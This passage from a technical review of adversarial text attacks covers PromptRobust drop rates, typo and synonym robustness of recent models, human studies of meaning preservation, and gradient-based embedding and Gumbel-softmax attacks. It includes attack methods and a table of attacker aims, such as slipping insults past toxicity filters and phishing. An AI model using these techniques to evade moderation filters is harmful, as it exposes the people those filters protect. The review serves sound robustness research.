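The benchmark reports a performance drop rate, which is the share of the original score that the attack removes:

drop rate = 1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the original instruction)

If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop rate is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. A negative rate means that the edit helped.

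BERT-Attack had the highest average drop rate at 0.33, followed by TextFooler at 0.31, translation at 0.22, TextBugger at 0.21 and DeepWordBug at 0.17. The two sentence-level attacks averaged 0.12 and 0.11. Drop rates varied much more across models than across attacks.

| Model | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | All seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
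| Llama 2 13B | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Prompts with worked examples lost 0.21 on average, compared with 0.33 or 0.34 for prompts without them. The examples show both the task and the form of the answer, so a model can probably still do the task when the instruction is damaged.

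### Problems with these figures

The paper reports that word-level attacks reduced performance by an average of 39% in its introduction, but 33% in its results section. The published averages for the two word-level attacks are 31% and 33%. Weighting all 13 datasets equally gives 34% and 35%, so neither calculation supports the 39% figure.

Vicuna's drop rate is relative to very low starting scores. With unaltered instructions, it correctly classified only 21% of sentences from film reviews. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so it must often have replied with something other than a label. Its drop rate of 0.83 on this dataset means its accuracy fell by only about 18 percentage points.

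In a separate test, the researchers combined their altered instructions with AdvGLUE, a collection of texts that other researchers had already altered. GPT-4 classified 64% of the film-review sentences correctly with the original instructions and none with the instructions altered by BERT-Attack. Random guessing would again have been right about half the time, so GPT-4 had probably stopped answering in the required form.

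Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that scoring methods often exaggerate how sensitive models are to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid answer matching and from scoring answers by their likelihood, both of which can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently. The study varied templates and did not test adversarial edits, so it does not show that the losses in *PromptRobust* are scoring artifacts, but it gives a reason to doubt their size.

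The researchers also tested GPT-4 differently from the other models. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so they reused prompts built against ChatGPT. GPT-4's average of 0.08 therefore measures how well those attacks transfer, and transfer was weak between other models too. BERT-Attack prompts built against ChatGPT had a drop rate of 0.05 on Flan-T5-large, compared with 0.21 for prompts built against Flan-T5-large itself. A direct attack on GPT-4 would probably have caused a larger drop.

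Even so, the transferred BERT-Attack prompts had a drop rate of 0.27 on GPT-4, while the transferred misspellings had almost no effect. Some of the word replacements changed the task, such as "address" in place of "answer". But when the researchers excluded prompts that human judges found unacceptable, BERT-Attack's average drop rate across all models fell only from 0.33 to 0.31.

### Do typos work by diverting attention?

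Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts shift a model's attention from the important words to the altered ones. In one example, attention moved from "awful" in the text to "Qetermine", a misspelling of "determine" in the instruction.

However, their "attention" scores are closely related to the gradient and deletion scores that attackers use to rank words, and are not the model's attention weights, which set how much each token's representation draws on the other tokens. Their scores show that the output had become sensitive to the misspelled word, but not that this change in sensitivity caused the error.

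Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured attention weights in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They misspelled 10% of the words by replacing one letter in each with a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. The resulting word fragments often received a larger share of the attention than their share of the text. Adding fillers such as "um" lengthened the text but did not have this effect, and it barely changed accuracy.

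They then tested whether the diverted attention caused the errors. They ran each model on 100 misspelled school mathematics problems, but made it use the attention patterns from the correctly spelled versions. If diversion were the whole cause, this should have restored accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the misspellings had lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points, and restoring the attention pattern lowered it by about 14 more. Restoring the original token embeddings instead recovered 56% of the loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. The results for the other models varied, but restoring attention alone never helped, since attending to the right position is of little use if the token there is wrong.

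Another experiment added an irrelevant sentence to problems. Swapping letters in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swapping them in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5, a drop small enough to be chance. Both kinds of edit diverted the model's attention, so the damage depends mostly on whether the model needs the altered words and can recover them from context.

Numbers are especially hard to recover. When a swap changed a number, models failed 77% of the problems they had solved in their original form, compared with 33% when it changed only words. But changing 48 to 84 creates a different problem, so some of the failures in mathematics are not evidence of adversarial examples.

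### Typos on newer models

The models in *PromptRobust* date from 2023 or earlier. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers misspelled about half the words but left equations alone. They also had GPT-4o reword the questions with different vocabulary. The table shows accuracy, with the drop rate in brackets.

| Model | Original | Misspelled | Reworded |
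|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% (0.05) | 78.6% (0.00) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% (0.13) | 69.1% (0.07) |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% (0.09) | 81.1% (0.01) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% (0.11) | 65.6% (0.01) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% (0.21) | 46.2% (−0.06) |

These models kept most of their accuracy under far more misspellings than a typical attack makes. The drop rates are not directly comparable with those in *PromptRobust*, because Romanou and colleagues made their typos at random, while *PromptRobust* used an algorithm to search for harmful edits.

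Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used lighter random typos and found losses of similar size. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Original | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
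| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored higher than the older GPT-4o on every kind of text, but it was not clearly more robust to typos. Neighbouring-key typos lowered its score by 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for GPT-4o, and swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 points, compared with 6.0.

Larger models often handle typos better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) tested models with typos in up to 16 tokens and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy but still lost some. In *LANTERN* (2026), however, typos lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-4 by 9.8% on a test of reasoning about stories, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. The smaller model may have had little accuracy to lose.

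Models of the same size can also differ widely in their robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 models identify what a user wants from a short request. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-7B by 11.7 percentage points and that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, by only 1.3. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy of all 41 on clean text, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. These figures come from a single run on 500 requests.

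### Which tasks and errors cause trouble

Typos do the least damage when a model needs only the general meaning of a text. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a typo rate of 10% barely affected the Qwen models' judgements of whether one sentence implies another. A rate of 70% reduced the models' accuracy on multi-step mathematics problems from about 40% to 27%.

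Models can also fail at writing code because they copy the altered words into their programs. Romanou and colleagues found that word-level edits, including misspellings and split words, reduced Qwen3-32B's success on programming problems from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model's variable names contained stray spaces, so the code did not run, although the logic was often still correct.

The effect of a typo also depends on the writing system. People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one wrong key can produce entirely different text. If someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), the software may produce a meaningless string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 questions. Swapped and replaced keystrokes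 consistently lowered accuracy. Choosing the wrong word with the same pronunciation, such as "oxidation" for "participation", had relatively little effect. A model can often infer the intended word from context, but a scrambled conversion may not contain enough information for either a model or a person to understand it.

### Does reasoning repair the damage?

A model that reasons before it answers could work out what a misspelled word was meant to be. Romanou and colleagues found that written reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 slightly. Typos and two other word-level edits lowered its accuracy by 2.38 points when it wrote out its reasoning and by 2.79 points when it did not.

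Neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with reasoning turned on and by 9.3 with it off. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. Their evidence is limited, because they tested only 100 questions per benchmark and the effect varied between benchmarks. Reasoning increased the loss from 6 to 23 points on a test of choosing how a passage continues, but reduced it from 16 to 8 on questions about everyday physics.

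The comparison of 41 models includes a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Typos lowered its accuracy by 25.9 points, far more than they lowered the accuracy of most comparable models. Its training also differed from theirs in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

### Synonyms are harder to judge

The rewording results suggest that newer models handle synonyms well. Of the five models in the table, only GPT-5 lost more than one point, and Llama 3.1 8B improved. But GPT-4o's rewordings were not designed to cause errors, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its standardised wording may have made some questions easier.

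The results in *Brittlebench* show that ordinary rewording has become a minor problem for most of these models, but they don't measure how the models would perform against an attacker who chooses the synonyms. A model can handle nearly every natural paraphrase and still fail on the few that a search like BERT-Attack's finds.

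## Does the altered text still mean the same to a reader?

An attack exposes an error only if the correct answer stays the same, so a changed prediction doesn't count if the edit turned "good" into "bad". Researchers usually try to keep the answer fixed by preserving the text's meaning, but this doesn't always work. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a task that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct answer. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the answer. Replacing "dull" with "dreadful" changes what a reviewer said, but the review is still negative.

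### How automatic checks let bad examples through

An attack may try thousands of candidates, so it relies on software to reject the unsuitable ones.

Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. By this measure, "good" is closer to "bad" (three edits) than to "great" (four). Edit distance is a better guide to meaning for misspellings, since readers can usually correct a wrong letter or two. But Formento, Foo and colleagues note in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (2023) that deleting one letter turns "she" into "he", which changes the answer if the task is to identify a person's gender.

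Word vectors can place opposites close together, as with "worst" and "better". Suppose that vectors had only two coordinates, one for context and one for sentiment, with "good" at (0.9, 0.3) and "bad" at (0.9, −0.3). Their cosine similarity would be

(0.9 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8

which would pass a threshold of 0.7.

TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news items. They found no opposites, but on average only about one of the 30 was a synonym listed in WordNet, usually for a different sense of the word from the one used in the text. About 27 had no listed relation to the original word. WordNet omits some acceptable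 replacements, so these figures probably understate how many neighbours were usable.

A synonym taken directly from WordNet may fit a different sense of the original word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a reasonable substitute, but WordNet also lists "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements made by Ren and colleagues' attack, which uses WordNet. They found that 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% came from a different sense. A program assigned the senses, so some of these classifications may be wrong.

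Sentence similarity scores compare vectors for whole passages, so changing one word in a long text may barely change its vector. Li, Ji and colleagues found that TextBugger changed more words in longer reviews without lowering their similarity scores, because the share of changed words stayed small.

How an attack applies the check also matters. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one rather than the original, so many small changes can add up to a large one. When they compared every version with the original, at almost the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

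Grammar checkers can't detect a change of meaning, since "a bad movie" is as grammatical as "a good movie". They also miss many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee report that LanguageTool, a widely used open-source checker, missed most wrong verb forms.

The attacker's search makes all these weaknesses worse. It tries candidates until one changes the label and passes the checks, so it tends to find the checks' mistakes as well as the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes attacking the checks directly to see how easily they fail.

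### What readers could still recognise

Three studies asked people to label original and altered texts, which tests whether the correct answer survived.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used 600 news items that their classifier had labelled correctly. They altered half with HotFlip, and the classifier mislabelled every altered item. At least three paid online workers labelled each item by topic. Li, Ji and colleagues collected about three labels for each of 500 original and 500 altered texts, drawn from film reviews and online comments. The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested nine attacks that replace whole words in short reviews.

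| Study | Main type of edit | Participants | Originals labelled correctly | Altered texts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Letters | At least 3 per item | 87.49% (median) | 85.71% (median) |
| TextBugger | Mostly misspellings | 297 | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Words | 378 | 88.78% | 71.86% |

Misspellings made almost no difference to readers, but word replacements often did. The texts and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Labelling is also a lenient test of meaning, because a reader can tell that a 200-word review is hostile even if several of its words make no sense.

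TextBugger's edits were also fairly hard to spot. Participants marked 30% of them as suspicious, compared with 38% of the errors already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to find, and replaced words were the hardest.

Formento and colleagues measured how much edits slow readers down by adapting a standard test in which people read a list of words aloud. In each altered word, they inserted an extra character into each gap between letters with 80% probability.

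| Inserted characters | Words read per minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 0% |
| Apostrophes only | 63 | 1.4% |
| Mixed punctuation | 32 | 6.2% |
| Letters | 7 | 71.4% |

Only two people took this test, so the exact speeds mean little, but the difference between apostrophes and letters is very large. Readers can skip an apostrophe inside a word, whereas an extra letter looks like part of the spelling. The text was also edited much more heavily than a targeted attack needs. In one example, adding a single apostrophe to make "withou't" changed the label of a negative review.

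The same two people rated grammar, and their ratings of the altered texts agreed no better than chance.

*PromptRobust* also had a small human check, in which Zhu, Wang and colleagues asked five evaluators whether 100 altered instructions still meant the same as the originals. The evaluators accepted the instructions at least 85% of the time, judging by the results caption, which describes the figure as an average across evaluators and attacks. The main text instead describes it as the share of subjects who found the instructions acceptable, but a share of five people can't be 85%. The evaluators' standard was also loose, since they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with".

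### Are synonym attacks valid?

Researchers who built the best-known synonym attacks said their edits preserved meaning. Jin and colleagues claimed this for TextFooler, and *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a human study in support of an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm. But many of the human studies behind such claims were tiny. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler's had two participants and BERT-Attack's had three.

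The wording of the question put to readers also affects the result. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two passages "similar" if only a few words differ, whatever those words are. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree". One TextFooler edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

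People can misjudge whether an edit preserves meaning even when asked directly. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added an example and stressed that fitting the same context was not enough.

They then collected ratings of 100 replacements from each of four attacks, shown in context, on a scale from 1 to 7. They counted a replacement as valid if it averaged at least 5, or "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, compared with 13% for Ren and colleagues' attack, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, another attack that uses BERT's predictions. BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity of the four, so a high similarity score did not ensure that people saw the same meaning.

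Most attacks replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of texts in which every replacement was valid:

p(valid text) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words, and q is the share of replacements that are valid. If q is 0.24, a text with one replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, but a text with three has only a 1.4% chance. The paper concludes that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

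This formula treats replacements as independent. If valid replacements cluster in certain texts, more texts are valid than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where all the valid replacements fall in the same 24% of texts, 24% of texts are valid however many words change. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too high, because readers may reject a combination of changes that they would accept individually.

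Dyrmishi and colleagues' results look much better for some of the same attacks. Participants correctly labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, not significantly below the 88.8% for originals. The figure was 74.8% for Ren and colleagues' attack, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two studies are compatible because they apply different standards. Hauser and colleagues require every replacement to preserve the meaning, while Dyrmishi and colleagues require only that readers still see the same sentiment. A clumsy synonym can fail the first test even if the review is still plainly negative. The second test is better for deciding whether a sentiment classifier made an error, and by that standard most of TextFooler's examples are real errors, but many of BAE's are not. *Elephant in the Room* also concludes that most of the attacks it compares fool classifiers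 but often fail to preserve the original label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, since participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The texts had at most 50 words, and the researchers deliberately included both lightly and heavily edited ones, so the average may be different for the texts an attacker would normally produce.

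Their findings on grammar are harder to interpret. They report that participants were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors, and saw fewer errors in more heavily edited texts. Both results are surprising, but would make sense if the answers were reversed in the analysis. The question was whether each text *respected* the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. This problem doesn't affect a separate question, in which participants saw the original beside the altered text. They said that the attack had introduced errors in 40.6% of cases, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts.

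### What happens when the limits are tighter

Morris and colleagues looked for similarity thresholds at which people would, on average, agree that the altered text kept its meaning. They raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 in the version they tested to 0.9, set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, and used LanguageTool to reject new grammatical errors. The table shows the success rates against BERT.

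| Texts | TextFooler | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

For the surviving examples from single-sentence reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18. People's accuracy at telling altered sentences from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In one of these examples, BERT changed its label from negative to positive when "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" became "Skip the films...". No reader would take that as praise for the film, so the new label is wrong.

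The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success rate the most. When Morris and colleagues removed it, the success rate on Yelp reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity instead raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 5.8%.

These low rates probably understate how often a valid attack exists. Hauser and colleagues point out that the thresholds also exclude replacements that people accepted despite lower similarity scores. With more moderate thresholds of 0.7 for words and 0.9 for sentences, they found success rates of 11.6% on news items and 25.2% on Yelp reviews.

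Looser limits also explain why TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic algorithm's. When Morris and colleagues applied the same limits to both searches, the genetic algorithm had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the tight ones, but it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

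Many researchers also require that readers not notice the edits. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats this as a necessary condition for an attack. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues accept noticeable errors only in examples meant to make models more robust, because in a real system a person or a grammar checker could catch the errors.

Many attackers only need readers to understand the altered text. Someone who misspells an insult to get it past a toxicity filter succeeds if the victim can still read it, even if the misspelling is obvious. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind as long as the content is intact.

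Edits need to be subtle when the attacker also has to deceive the reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that awkward wording would expose a phishing email or a fake news story. Their participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21% of the originals, so many of these attacks would work poorly for fraud.

The right standard therefore depends on the purpose.

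| Purpose | What has to survive | Do the edits have to go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting abuse past a filter | The insult | No |
| Sharing a banned document | The content | No |
| Phishing or fake news | The false claim and its credibility | Yes |
| Hiding plagiarism from a checker | The argument and correct grammar | Yes, if a teacher reads the essay |
| Testing a model for errors | The correct answer | No |

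Visible misspellings threaten toxicity filters more than their appearance suggests, because a misspelled insult keeps its meaning, whereas a synonym may soften it. Lookalike characters are better suited to deception because the text can look unchanged.

If no person reads the text, the attacker may not need it to make sense. For example, a passage planted in a search collection only has to rank highly to displace useful results.

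## Can an attacker change the embeddings instead of the text?

An attacker with white-box access can shift a word's embedding slightly, but a system that accepts only text can't take the altered numbers as input, so the attacker has to turn them back into words.

### Moving an embedding and finding the nearest word

The simplest attack applies the fast gradient sign method, described earlier for images, to each embedding, moving every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then finds the entry in the model's embedding table closest to the shifted embedding and substitutes that word. *Elephant in the Room* also tests a variant that moves the embedding in proportion to the gradient instead of using only the signs.

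Suppose a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings correctly labels "It was a dull film" as negative. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of "dull" is (0.1, 1.0). The last column of the table gives the change in loss, estimated from this gradient, if each word replaced "dull".

| Word | Embedding | Distance from (1.2, 1.2) | Distance from (1.5, 1.5) | Estimated change in loss |
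|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0 |
| tedious | (1.5, 0.9) | 0.42 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| slow | (0.8, 2.0) | 0.89 | 0.86 | +0.98 |

With ε = 0.2, the embedding of "dull" moves to (1.2, 1.2), which raises the loss by an estimated 0.22. The nearest word is still "dull", so the text doesn't change. With ε = 0.5, the embedding moves to (1.5, 1.5), which raises the loss by an estimated 0.55. The nearest word is now "tedious", which would lower the loss slightly, so converting the embedding back to a word undoes the gain. HotFlip's rule would have chosen "slow", because it scores real words directly and ignores how far away they are.

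Li, Ji and colleagues used two versions of this method as baselines for TextBugger. The gradient-sign version succeeded on 25.0% to 41.1% of reviews, depending on the classifier and dataset. The other version used DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly estimates the smallest change that would switch the label and moves the input accordingly. This version succeeded on 23.9% to 35.2% of reviews. TextBugger succeeded on at least 80%.

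DeepFool normally stops only when the shifted input has changed the label, so most of its failures probably came from converting the embeddings back to words. The gradient-sign version can shift every embedding but changed only 4.3% to 10.6% of the words, so most embeddings probably stayed closest to their original words, as in the example with ε = 0.2.

Larger steps cause a different problem. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises the method for producing nonsense by treating all words as equally vulnerable and replacing them all. One attack in *Elephant in the Room* avoids this by introducing the replacements one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable words.

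### Keeping the embeddings close to real words

Another remedy is to let an embedding move only towards other real words. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) describes an attack that finds the largest such shift in a text and substitutes the word it points to. In one review, changing "this" to "that" changed the label from negative to positive. Earlier embedding methods rarely produced usable texts like this. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) replaces the nearest-word search with a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct text from embeddings.

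*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) introduces PEZ, a method that converts the embeddings to real words at every step instead of only at the end. PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest real words but applies it to a separate continuous copy, so small moves can add up. In the example, suppose each step adds 0.2 times the gradient. After two steps the copy is at (1.04, 1.4), still nearest to "dull", and after three it is at (1.06, 1.6), nearest to "slow".

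Converting embeddings to tokens only at the end can still fail completely on recent models. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tried to make two small language models answer in German. He added 20 embeddings, which did not have to match any token, to each of 30 prompts and adjusted them until the models' internal activations resembled those of a model steered towards German. Gemma-2-2B then answered in German 97% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 93%. When Akar replaced each embedding with its nearest token, both rates fell to 0%.

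Suitable token sequences did exist, but the nearest tokens were the wrong ones. With the same target activations, a direct search over tokens made Gemma answer in German for 53% of prompts and Qwen for 80%.

### Optimising probabilities instead of words

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues instead let each position in the text hold a mixture of tokens. They adjust the mixtures by gradient descent, then draw real tokens from them. Replacing a discrete choice with a continuous one is called continuous relaxation.

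The attacker starts with a matrix Θ that has one row per position and one column per vocabulary item. A softmax turns each row into probabilities π, and the model receives the corresponding average of the token embeddings:

e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j)

In the earlier example, a position that is 70% "dull" and 30% "slow" has the embedding 0.7 × (1.0, 1.0) + 0.3 × (0.8, 2.0) = (0.94, 1.3).

A mixture can mislead the model even if neither word would do so alone. The attacker could avoid this by drawing real tokens during the optimisation, but a draw jumps from one token to another, so it has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax is a compromise that behaves almost like a random draw but changes smoothly with Θ:

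π̃ᵢⱼ = exp[(Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T] / Σᵥ exp[(Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T]

Each g is a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature T controls how close the result is to a single token.

Suppose Θ is 2.0 for "dull" and 1.0 for "slow", which gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the random numbers are 0.1 and 1.6, the totals are 2.1 and 2.6, so "slow" leads. At T = 1 the mixture is 62% "slow", and at T = 0.1 it is more than 99% "slow". Over many draws, "slow" leads 27% of the time, which matches its probability. Because the random numbers are added to Θ, the attacker can still calculate how a small change in Θ would affect the loss.

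Guo and colleagues minimise the following total, averaged over random draws:

L(Θ) = ℓ(π̃, y) + λ₁ · NLL(π̃) + λ₂ · [1 − R(x, π̃)]

- The adversarial term ℓ is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, plus a safety margin, with a minimum of zero. Unlike J, it falls as the attack improves.
- NLL measures how unlikely a language model finds the text, so minimising it encourages fluent writing.
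- R is BERTScore, which matches each original token to the most similar token in the altered text, using vectors that reflect context.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between misleading the model, fluency and similarity. Every term must be differentiable, which *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for text optimisation, lists as a general requirement of continuous relaxation. An ordinary grammar checker isn't differentiable, so an attacker can apply it only to the finished texts.

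At the start, Θ strongly favours the original tokens. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attacker draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first one that the model mislabels. The whole process takes about 20 seconds per text.

### Results and quality of the altered texts

The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers. In the transfer attack, Guo and colleagues optimised Θ on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 of the resulting texts on BERT, using only the labels it returned.

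| Texts | No attack | White-box | Transfer from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.1% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 12.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 11.4% | 13.6% |

The white-box and transfer attacks both did better than the two score-based attacks on all three datasets. On Yelp, the transfer attack also beat the white-box attack. It could try ten times as many texts, and those texts were less similar to the originals, with an average sentence similarity of 0.83 instead of 0.94.

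The transfer attack also worked better when the source model was trained on the same data as the target. When Guo and colleagues used a GPT-2 classifier trained on IMDB to attack a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, the target's accuracy fell only to 26.1%.

The fluency term prevents obvious nonsense but doesn't preserve facts. One news item reported that the European Commission was about to approve membership talks with Turkey. Without the fluency term, the altered text contained fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage". With the term, the words were mostly real, but "Barcelona" had replaced "Turkey".

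Some published examples may not be errors. In one, the first sentence said that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits "where available", and the second said that the maximum in water had "no assigned value". The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the model switched from "contradiction" to "entailment". The new answer may well be right, because the edit reversed the second sentence's claim.

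Guo and colleagues also gave annotators ten seconds to pick the altered text from a pair. Annotators succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 78% for text altered by BAE and 50% for guessing, so the edits were only slightly less noticeable than BAE's. The test did not measure whether the original label was still correct after the edits.

The optimisation works on tokens, but the target receives text and tokenizes it again, which can produce different tokens. For example, "jui" and "cy" join to form "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed in this way. Guo and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures after tokenizing the texts again, so the figures include this effect.

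### Misspelling words for models that read word pieces

With continuous relaxation, an attacker can also use gradients to choose misspellings for models that read word pieces, where HotFlip's letter gradients don't work. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) treats a misspelling as the replacement of one word piece with another. If "dallas" is split into "da", "ll" and "as", replacing "ll" with "11" gives "da11as".

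The attacker first ranks the words by the length of their gradients. Common words are usually single tokens, so the attacker splits each chosen word into at least three pieces, with the first and last as long as possible. The attacker changes only the middle pieces, so the tokenizer is more likely to split the misspelled word in the same places later.

The attacker then optimises a Gumbel-softmax mixture for the middle pieces. Two extra terms in the loss favour replacements that look like the original piece and have the same length. To measure visual similarity, Liu and colleagues drew every piece in Helvetica and converted the images to vectors with an image-recognition network. They calculated the adversarial loss for both the mixture and the most probable single piece, so the attack could not rely on a mixture that no real text can reproduce.

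The table compares attacks on a BERT news classifier with an original accuracy of 95.1%.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3.2% | 17.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | 3.5% | 76.3 |
| DeepWordBug | 23.7% | 23.4 |

When Liu and colleagues chose the words at random instead of ranking them, accuracy fell only to 54.2%, so the ranking accounted for much of the attack's strength. Removing both the visual and length terms lowered accuracy slightly more than the full attack did, to 2.4%, but more than doubled the number of edits.

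They report about six queries per text, which evidently excludes the 300 rounds of optimisation. The attack also makes more edits than necessary. Charmer, the score-based search described earlier, misled a BERT news classifier about as often with an average of 3.7 edits. Gradients through word pieces can therefore produce misspellings that work, but searching directly over characters finds ones that need fewer edits.

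Tokenizing the text again caused more changes than it did in Guo and colleagues' attack. For 31.2% of the altered words, the tokenizer produced different pieces from the ones the attacker had chosen. Only 3% of attacks failed as a result, perhaps because any unfamiliar split hides the word.

Readers also had more trouble with these texts than with TextBugger's. Three evaluators labelled 90.3% of original news items correctly but 80.8% of altered ones, so some of the successful attacks probably led readers to the wrong label too. The evaluators spotted 93.4% of the altered words in news items and could correct 82.4%.

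### Relaxation on large language models

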